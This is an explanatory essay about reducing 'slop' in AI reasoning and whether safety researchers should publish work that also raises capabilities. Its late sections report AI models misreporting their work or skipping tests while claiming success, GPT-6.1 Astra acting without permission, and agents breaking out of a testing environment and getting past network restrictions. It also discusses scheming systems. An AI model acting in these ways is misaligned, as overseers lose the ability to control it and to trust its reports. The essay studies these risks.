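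Labels don't make a model's answers consistent with one another, so he adds further requirements. One is invertibility, which means that the model's answers to a question and to its reverse must match. Suppose Ann and Ben are equally likely to have written a text. When the model writes as Ann, it uses a certain phrase with probability 0.20, and when it writes as Ben, with probability 0.05. Somebody now shows the model a text that contains the phrase and asks who wrote it. Bayes' law, the rule for reversing probabilities of this kind, gives:

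P(Ann | phrase) = (0.50 × 0.20) ÷ (0.50 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.05) = 0.100 ÷ 0.125 = 0.80

If the model answers 0.50, its beliefs are incoherent. It writes as if the phrase were typical of Ann, but its guess about the author doesn't reflect this. Training would penalise the gap. For the penalty, Demski suggests something like the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here the divergence is 0.80 × ln(0.80 ÷ 0.50) + 0.20 × ln(0.20 ÷ 0.50), or about 0.19, and it falls to zero if the model answers 0.80.

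Demski's brother ran into this fault when he gave Claude samples of his emails to imitate. Claude described his style as clear, concise and professional, and then wrote emails that could have come from Spock, the coldly logical character in Star Trek. In his own emails, the brother examined different options and put numbers on his uncertainty. If the model had been invertible, its description of his style would have made emails like his more likely.

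Transitivity means that two steps give the same result as the single step that combines them. If a user asks for a woman's father and then for that man's father, the model should name the same person it would name as her paternal grandfather. Paraphrase invariance means that the answer doesn't depend on the wording, so questions that say "father" and "male parent" must get the same answer. Demski points out that this requirement works much like extra training data, because whatever the model learns under one wording then applies to the others. It is one way to make beliefs spread, as he asked for in 2025.

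One reader doubted that invertibility was reasonable. A model can work out from the date 10 January 2026 that it is a Saturday and that the moon is in its last quarter, but nobody could recover the date from those two facts. The version based on Bayes' law avoids this objection because it only requires the model to spread its probability over all the dates that fit.

A more serious limitation is that a coherent model can still be wrong. Suppose that Ann actually uses the phrase with probability 0.05 and Ben with probability 0.20. The correct probability that Ann wrote the text is then 0.20, but the model that answers 0.80 is consistent with its own false estimates for the two authors. Training could also close the original gap in the wrong way, by leaving the answer at 0.50 and teaching the model to use the phrase equally often for both authors. Demski concedes that a summary can fit well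 with the model's other answers without being accurate. Similarly, a model's beliefs could be consistent and still include the false belief that a flawed safety method works.

Consistency makes an isolated false belief harder to maintain. A consistent model that accepted the bad step in the √2 proof would also have to accept the parallel "proof" that √4 is irrational, which contradicts its knowledge that √4 = 2. Consistency helps most when the model already knows enough to catch its error, and least when its beliefs are mistaken throughout.

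Demski reported no experiments on his proposals, but other researchers have trained models for a narrower kind of consistency. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) added misleading cues to questions, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to reason as it had without the cues. Training against one type of cue cut biased reasoning by 86% on new tasks, and by an average of 37% for types of cue not used in training.

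In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried similar training on the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model became less likely to adopt a user's mistaken belief or obey a harmful request with jailbreak text around it. Demski wants coherence to fix both of these faults, so the result is encouraging for him. But these experiments train the model to match its own answer to the plain question, so if that answer is wrong, the model learns to give it more consistently.

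### Expert feedback and habits of checking

Demski had proposed a more practical remedy in April 2024, in *LLMs for Alignment Research*. He wanted AI engineers to work in pairs or teams with safety researchers, who would use the engineers' tools in their own research and report what went wrong. The researchers would need their own approach to safety, because Demski feared that people whose whole plan was to have AI do alignment research would lose touch with the problem they were trying to solve.

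Demski also thought that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down gave a model far too little information. In the tool he imagined, a researcher would highlight a faulty passage, such as an invented reference, and choose or write a correction. The system would then propose a new principle for the model to follow and show examples of its effects, so that the researcher could revise the principle before adopting it. This would help with faults that experts can see, but it would not help the team in Wentworth's story, who saw none.

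Seth Herd, an alignment researcher with a background in neuroscience, wants models to do more of the checking themselves. Herd's *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* (2026) is about metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. People use it when they decide to double-check a step, argue against a favourite conclusion or judge how much effort a question deserves. Herd thinks people do this so automatically that they rarely notice it or write it down, which leaves language models with little to learn it from.

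The studies that Herd cites, all from 2025, suggest that models have some of these skills but use them badly. Kargupta and colleagues compared the written reasoning of 18 models with that of people who thought aloud about the same problems. The people spent much more time planning and monitoring their thinking, while the models often rechecked claims they had already verified. Prompting the models towards a more useful way of thinking improved results substantially in some cases but worsened them almost as often. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often did worse than ordinary ones on AbstentionBench, a test of whether models decline questions that have no answer. Some expressed doubt while reasoning and then answered confidently, which supports Demski's low opinion of the reasoning models of that time.

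Training looks more promising than prompting. According to Herd, one group found that reasoning models often failed to criticise their own work usefully and repeated the same error, but that a modest amount of training on critiques greatly improved performance on difficult mathematics. Answers are easiest to check in mathematics, however. One commenter argued that current training often rewards slop when a model is talking to people, so better metacognition might reduce slop a lot in code and only slightly in conversation. Herd agreed that this cause of slop would remain, but expected developers to care more about correct answers as AI took over more paid work.

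Self-knowledge also has risks. Herd acknowledges that better metacognition would make a misaligned system more competent. Demski sees some danger in his own suggestion of training a model to report statistics about its behaviour, because this could make the model more aware of its situation. A commenter on that essay noted that a model that knows how accurate it is in each area can make plans that are more likely to succeed.

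## Whether safety researchers should publish work that reduces slop

Methods that make a model reason better usually make it more capable too, so a safety researcher who finds one has to decide whom to tell. The usual approach has been to keep dual-use work secret or disclose it carefully. Many safety researchers favour differential progress, meaning work that advances safety more than capabilities. Some ask colleagues never to push the limits of AI on purpose, but accept that alignment research may do so as a side effect. Several people Demski knows see a risk even in logical induction, because mainstream developers might use ideas from it to build more capable AI.

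In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* and his replies to its commenters, Demski argues for more openness about work on slop. His argument has four premises:

- The leading labs will race ahead whatever outside safety researchers do.
- The likeliest route to disaster is the one in Wentworth's story, where people wrongly believe that they have solved the alignment problem.
- Less sloppy AI would prevent more such mistakes than its added speed would cause.
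- Outsiders must share their ideas early if they want labs to listen.

If all four are true, safety researchers and capabilities researchers want the same thing here, and secrecy does more harm than good. Demski acknowledges that preventing jailbreaks and confabulation is an old goal. He thinks the new part is this shared interest, which might persuade some safety researchers to work on capabilities or to publish work they would otherwise have withheld.

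Demski compares humanity to a large group of people crossing unfamiliar country. Nobody can leave the group, everyone will probably share the same fate, and a member may well distrust how the group makes decisions. If most of the group thinks jumping off cliffs is a good idea, a sensible member won't point out the nearest cliff. But plenty of other information would help everyone, and he thinks this includes ways of reducing slop.

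### World A and World B

Simon Skade, a commenter, asked Demski for a concrete example of work worth publishing. Demski answered with a story about an imaginary method he called "belief propagation", which ensures that a model that can use a piece of information in one context will also use it in almost every other context where it matters.

In World A, the inventors keep the method secret to avoid advancing capabilities. Two years later, the imagined GPT7 proposes safety measures and argues for them with superhuman persuasiveness. The measures are inadequate, but they become the standard approach. By then the inventors can no longer get people to consider their method, and humans go extinct relatively soon afterward.

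In World B, the inventors publish immediately. The method is so good that it replaces the reinforcement learning behind current reasoning models. Two years later, GPT7 assesses its own safety proposals realistically, and good arguments beat bad ones far more often. AI progresses faster than in World A but is much safer.

Demski called the story extreme and admitted that it assumes an unrealistically brilliant insight. The story also assumes that no lab discovers the method independently during the two years of secrecy. If a lab would have found it within a few months, publishing it would do little good or harm.

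Skade thought work on belief propagation was too central to AI capabilities to publish. He preferred to hope that GPT7 would not yet be very good at speeding up AI research, which would leave people much more time. He also doubted that labs would ignore a real breakthrough. Its inventors should be able to show impressive results for the computing power they used, and he imagined a more than tenfold efficiency gain on a small model. If a lab cared so little about alignment that even this didn't persuade it, he thought the outlook would be poor whatever method it adopted.

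### When to tell the labs

Skade suggested doing the research in secret, perhaps sharing it with a few trusted people, and waiting to see whether the leading labs made a serious joint effort at alignment. He suggested approaching them once they had only about two to eight months left before competition pushed them into letting AI improve AI at full speed. He expected the labs to keep the secret for a few months, or perhaps a year, before it leaked.

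His reason was that he expected little useful alignment work from AI, apart from some mathematics, until a few months before superintelligence. If most of the benefit to alignment comes at the end, revealing a method early mainly gives capabilities researchers more time to use it.

"This just seems doomed to me," Demski replied. He expected training runs to keep getting more expensive and outsiders to find it ever harder to do anything significant. If the plan was for big labs to listen eventually, he thought it better to start early.

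Skade's plan requires outsiders to recognise the last few months when they come, and he conceded that they might never see signs clear enough to be confident. But if researchers start early, a lab can take the gain in capability and ignore the safety argument that came with it, a risk Demski's reply doesn't address.

Demski and Skade agreed about some kinds of publication. Skade would happily publish material that teaches people to think more effectively, or a language for reasoning about probabilities, even though AI might pick up the same techniques. Demski said his position extended this view much further. He argued that when people and AI work closely together, it hardly matters which becomes more rational, provided that scheming is not the main short-term worry. He added that no such method should greatly increase the chance of scheming.

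Demski also cites a precedent in Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, who saw the danger from AI early and decided to teach people to reason better. Demski finds it very plausible that the resulting movement accelerated AI overall, but he thinks that without Yudkowsky there might be almost no field of AI safety. Nobody can test these claims, and even if Demski is right, a lab can use a better-reasoning model for capabilities work far sooner than a movement can teach people.

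### How many days a safety gain costs

The commenter who had called slop mere weakness thought Demski was assuming, without justification, that a researcher can reduce slop without bringing dangerous AI closer by the same amount. A defender replied that Demski had in mind work that brings the abilities useful for safety research something like three days closer for every day it brings dangerous abilities closer. The commenter put the ratio at one to one.

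Suppose that both kinds of ability are 100 days away, and that somebody publishes an advance that brings dangerous AI one day closer:

| | No publication | One to one | Three to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that can help safety research arrives | Day 100 | Day 99 | Day 97 |
| Dangerous AI arrives | Day 100 | Day 99 | Day 99 |
| Days of safety research without the AI's help | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| Days of safety research with its help | 0 | 0 | 2 |

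At one to one, safety researchers lose a day and get nothing for it. At two to one, they give up two unaided days for one day with the AI's help, so the exchange is worthwhile only if the AI more than doubles their daily output. At three to one, they give up three unaided days for two aided ones, and everyone has one day less overall. An aided day would then have to achieve more than one and a half unaided days.

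The commenter based the one-to-one ratio on the view that current AI falls short of dangerous superintelligence mainly because it lacks the ability to form a coherent and correct understanding of any complex subject. Gaining that ability, the commenter argued, amounts to getting rid of slop. The commenter accepted that some tools do better than one to one. JargonBot, for example, which explains technical terms on LessWrong, helps safety researchers slightly and hardly brings dangerous AI any closer. But the commenter joked that if safety researchers simply wanted more helpful AI, they could all hibernate for six months and then get back to work.

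The defender mostly agreed about what AI lacks but thought it could become capable in one field before the others. An AI might understand enough to speed up safety research without being superintelligent at everything that would make it dangerous. It might not even need to reason well about minds, since it could help a human researcher by producing many clever new mathematical concepts to sift through. Skade took a middle position. He thought some forms of intelligence, closer to wisdom than to raw cleverness, matter more for solving alignment than for building superintelligence, but were still too central to capabilities for him to publish work on them.

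Demski objected to measuring capabilities as a single number and did not defend a ratio. He returned to his point that an AI's performance drops sharply at the edge of what it has mastered. He conceded that better extrapolation would probably make AI's abilities grow a lot faster, but thought it would also remove these hidden drops.

The commenter replied that AI must get better at extrapolating on the way to superintelligence. In the commenter's view, the harms and benefits of that improvement will therefore arrive whatever safety researchers do, so they might as well do other useful work until capabilities researchers work it out. Speeding up the improvement would help only if it also left more time between the improvement and superintelligence. That would require some other constraint on superintelligence that is stronger today than it will be in 20 years. A shortage of computing power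 is the obvious candidate, but the commenter thought the world already had far more computing power than superintelligence would need, while acknowledging that plenty of people would disagree.

Later events partly support both sides. By autumn 2026, AI was much better at proving theorems than at choosing experiments, so one useful ability can arrive well before others. But the labs developed the mathematical systems themselves, as the commenter who advised waiting would have expected.

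Researchers could replace some of this guesswork with measurement. In another online discussion, one participant suggested scoring a model's general ability and safety separately to see how much a technique changes each. Researchers could test the consistency training described earlier this way. If it made models less sycophantic without raising their general scores, it would look better than a one-to-one trade between safety and capability. But researchers still couldn't tell from these scores how many days the technique had taken off the time to superintelligence, which is what the two sides disagree about.

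### The running teenager

A third commenter asked what would stop people from using less sloppy models to accelerate capabilities research just as much as safety research. The gap between the two would then stay the same or grow, and the world would have less time to react. If the main benefit was to remove one of the labs' false reasons for confidence, the commenter thought this wasn't worth the extra speed, because people who want to race ahead can already find plenty of other reasons.

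Demski agreed that work on reducing slop would very probably accelerate capabilities. But he thought that describing the situation as a single race between safety and capabilities left out too much, since there is no precise finish line and extinction would follow many earlier mistakes of different kinds and sizes. He argued that less sloppy AI helps everybody make fewer mistakes.

Demski then asked readers to imagine an incautious teenager who is always running around and will eventually run off a cliff. Somebody can give the teenager magic sneakers that increase running speed but also improve reaction time, perception of obstacles and even wisdom. The teenager might reach the cliff sooner but might also stop just short of it. Demski considered the decision a tough call. He would give the teenager the sneakers if he cared most about the chance of the teenager living to adulthood, and withhold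 them if he cared most about how long the teenager is likely to remain a teenager. He would also withhold them if the teenager had no chance of survival either way.

Suppose that the teenager has a 10% chance of reaching adulthood without the shoes and 30% with them, but will probably fall two years earlier if the shoes don't work. Most people would accept that risk. If the shoes add a lot of speed and only a little wisdom, the chance might drop to 5%, and nobody would have a reason to hand them over. Demski stipulates that the shoes add wisdom, so the analogy explains what he values but doesn't resolve the third commenter's doubt that they would add enough.

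### Faults that nobody can see

Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, raised a more awkward objection in 2026, in the comments on Greenblatt's post about misaligned models. Dai distinguished between an AI that doesn't try very hard at alignment research because it cares more about appearing to succeed, and an AI that tries hard but makes innocent mistakes because the problems are beyond it. Lack of effort is fairly easy to spot because it also affects simple tasks, and Dai thought it was already contributing to public hostility towards AI. Innocent mistakes on the hardest problems are much less visible, so they might be the more serious danger.

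Dai then imagined that developers solve the problem of effort. In this scenario, their models seem well aligned but still can't reliably solve hard alignment problems, and their solutions look good both to people and to the models themselves. A lab would have more reason to trust such a model than one that skipped its tests and claimed to have finished.

If Dai is right, work on slop could make things worse by only partly succeeding. Suppose a lab now rejects 40 of every 100 AI-written safety proposals for obvious faults and wrongly accepts 5 with hidden ones. Better training removes the obvious faults, and the lab relaxes its checks. If the lab then accepts 10 proposals with hidden faults out of every 100, it is in more danger even though the model has improved.

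Demski's proposals cover some of this. He wants models to recognise the limits of their knowledge, and a model that did so on hard alignment problems would not rate its own bad solutions as adequate. But this is the hardest part of his programme to train or test, whereas labs already have a commercial reason to fix visible faults because customers complain about them. Dai's objection therefore counts more against publishing general improvements than against publishing a method that exposes hidden errors.

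### Supporters

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought much of Demski's proposal was very similar to the work on automated alignment research that Jan Leike and his collaborators were doing there. He encouraged anyone who wanted to accelerate the capabilities most relevant to alignment to contact Leike. So at least one leading lab was already pursuing something close to Demski's aim in early 2025. That made the lab more likely to listen to outsiders, but also more likely to make the same advances without them.

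Another reader was already working on such methods but was unsure about telling a leading lab the details, and asked how anyone could be sure that alignment would gain more than capabilities. Demski answered that if people expect to die because of slop at big labs, they should fight slop at big labs, which seemed to him to require a lot of sharing. He added that, under some further "semi-plausible" assumptions, if somebody else is already building superintelligence and will definitely get there first, it makes sense to give them any safety technology you have.

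He wasn't certain of this, and he admitted that sharing would do harm if slop turned out not to be what kills people. For example, if the first powerful systems are schemers, making them more coherent would make them more capable opponents. Skade thought slop was only slightly more likely than scheming to be the cause of disaster, which would make sharing a large risk.

Another supporter thought less sloppy AI might be worth pursuing even if the danger was split between a misaligned first system and a well-meaning one that helps to misalign the next. This commenter had come to see Wentworth's story as one of the leading routes to disaster. Refusing to speed up progress in the hope of a long delay or a complete halt now struck them as unrealistic, and steering progress seemed better. They argued that more clever people join capabilities research every day, so safety researchers can't count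 on being the only ones to have a good idea. But this argument supports publishing only when an idea helps alignment more than capabilities, so it does not settle the dispute over the ratio.

### Whether a lab would heed its own AI

One commenter thought that labs would build superintelligence whatever their AI advised. In his largest concession, Demski agreed that outsiders should share almost nothing relevant to capabilities with the leading labs unless those labs would take their own AI's doubts about safety seriously.

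This condition is hard to combine with his assumption that labs are racing ahead anyway. He needs labs that would keep going even if outsiders withheld their ideas, but would stop if their own AI expressed doubt. Such labs could exist. The lab in Wentworth's story goes ahead because it believes it has solved the problem, so an honest answer from its AI might have stopped it. Skade imagined an early AI that admits it can't solve alignment and advises people to stop scaling and spend some years on the problem with very capable human researchers, but thought this quite unlikely as things stood.

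By autumn 2026 the labs looked less set on racing than Demski had assumed. That summer, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused much of its model development for two weeks, as Seetharaman reported. In August, Anthropic still insisted that its safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon agreed, according to Isaac's New York Times article *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (2026). Amodei expected that progress would "still seem fast" even at the slower pace.

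If the labs do slow down, publishing an advance in capabilities could use up the time gained, which weakens Demski's argument. But a cautious lab is also more likely to act on an honest warning, which strengthens it.

Later that month, OpenAI cancelled a release over faults much like those Demski describes. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had been planned for October. It was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users about what it had done and more likely to press ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. The false reports resemble those Greenblatt had received from Claude, and they were part of the reason OpenAI held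 back a more capable product.

This is some evidence that a lab will give up a commercial advantage when it sees a warning, but the warning came from tests, not from an AI's judgment that it was unsafe to proceed. OpenAI's safety overview for the earlier GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use of a model. Such a check can stop a model that visibly misbehaves, but in Wentworth's story the lab's researchers can find nothing wrong with the answer they have, so the AI's own doubts might be the only warning.

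OpenAI also cancelled a release without abandoning the underlying model. According to 鲍's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *开发者大会前夜，OpenAI取消原定发布的GPT-6.1 Astra*, the company planned to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning and use it for later GPT-6 models. The report adds that OpenAI had separately paused training of its most capable models the week before, after an agent got past network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot, and would resume only once it was confident in its safeguards. By mid-November, about seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. A lab that delays a product for a few weeks to fix faults it can measure might still refuse to stop for years if its AI says it doesn't know how to align a superintelligence.
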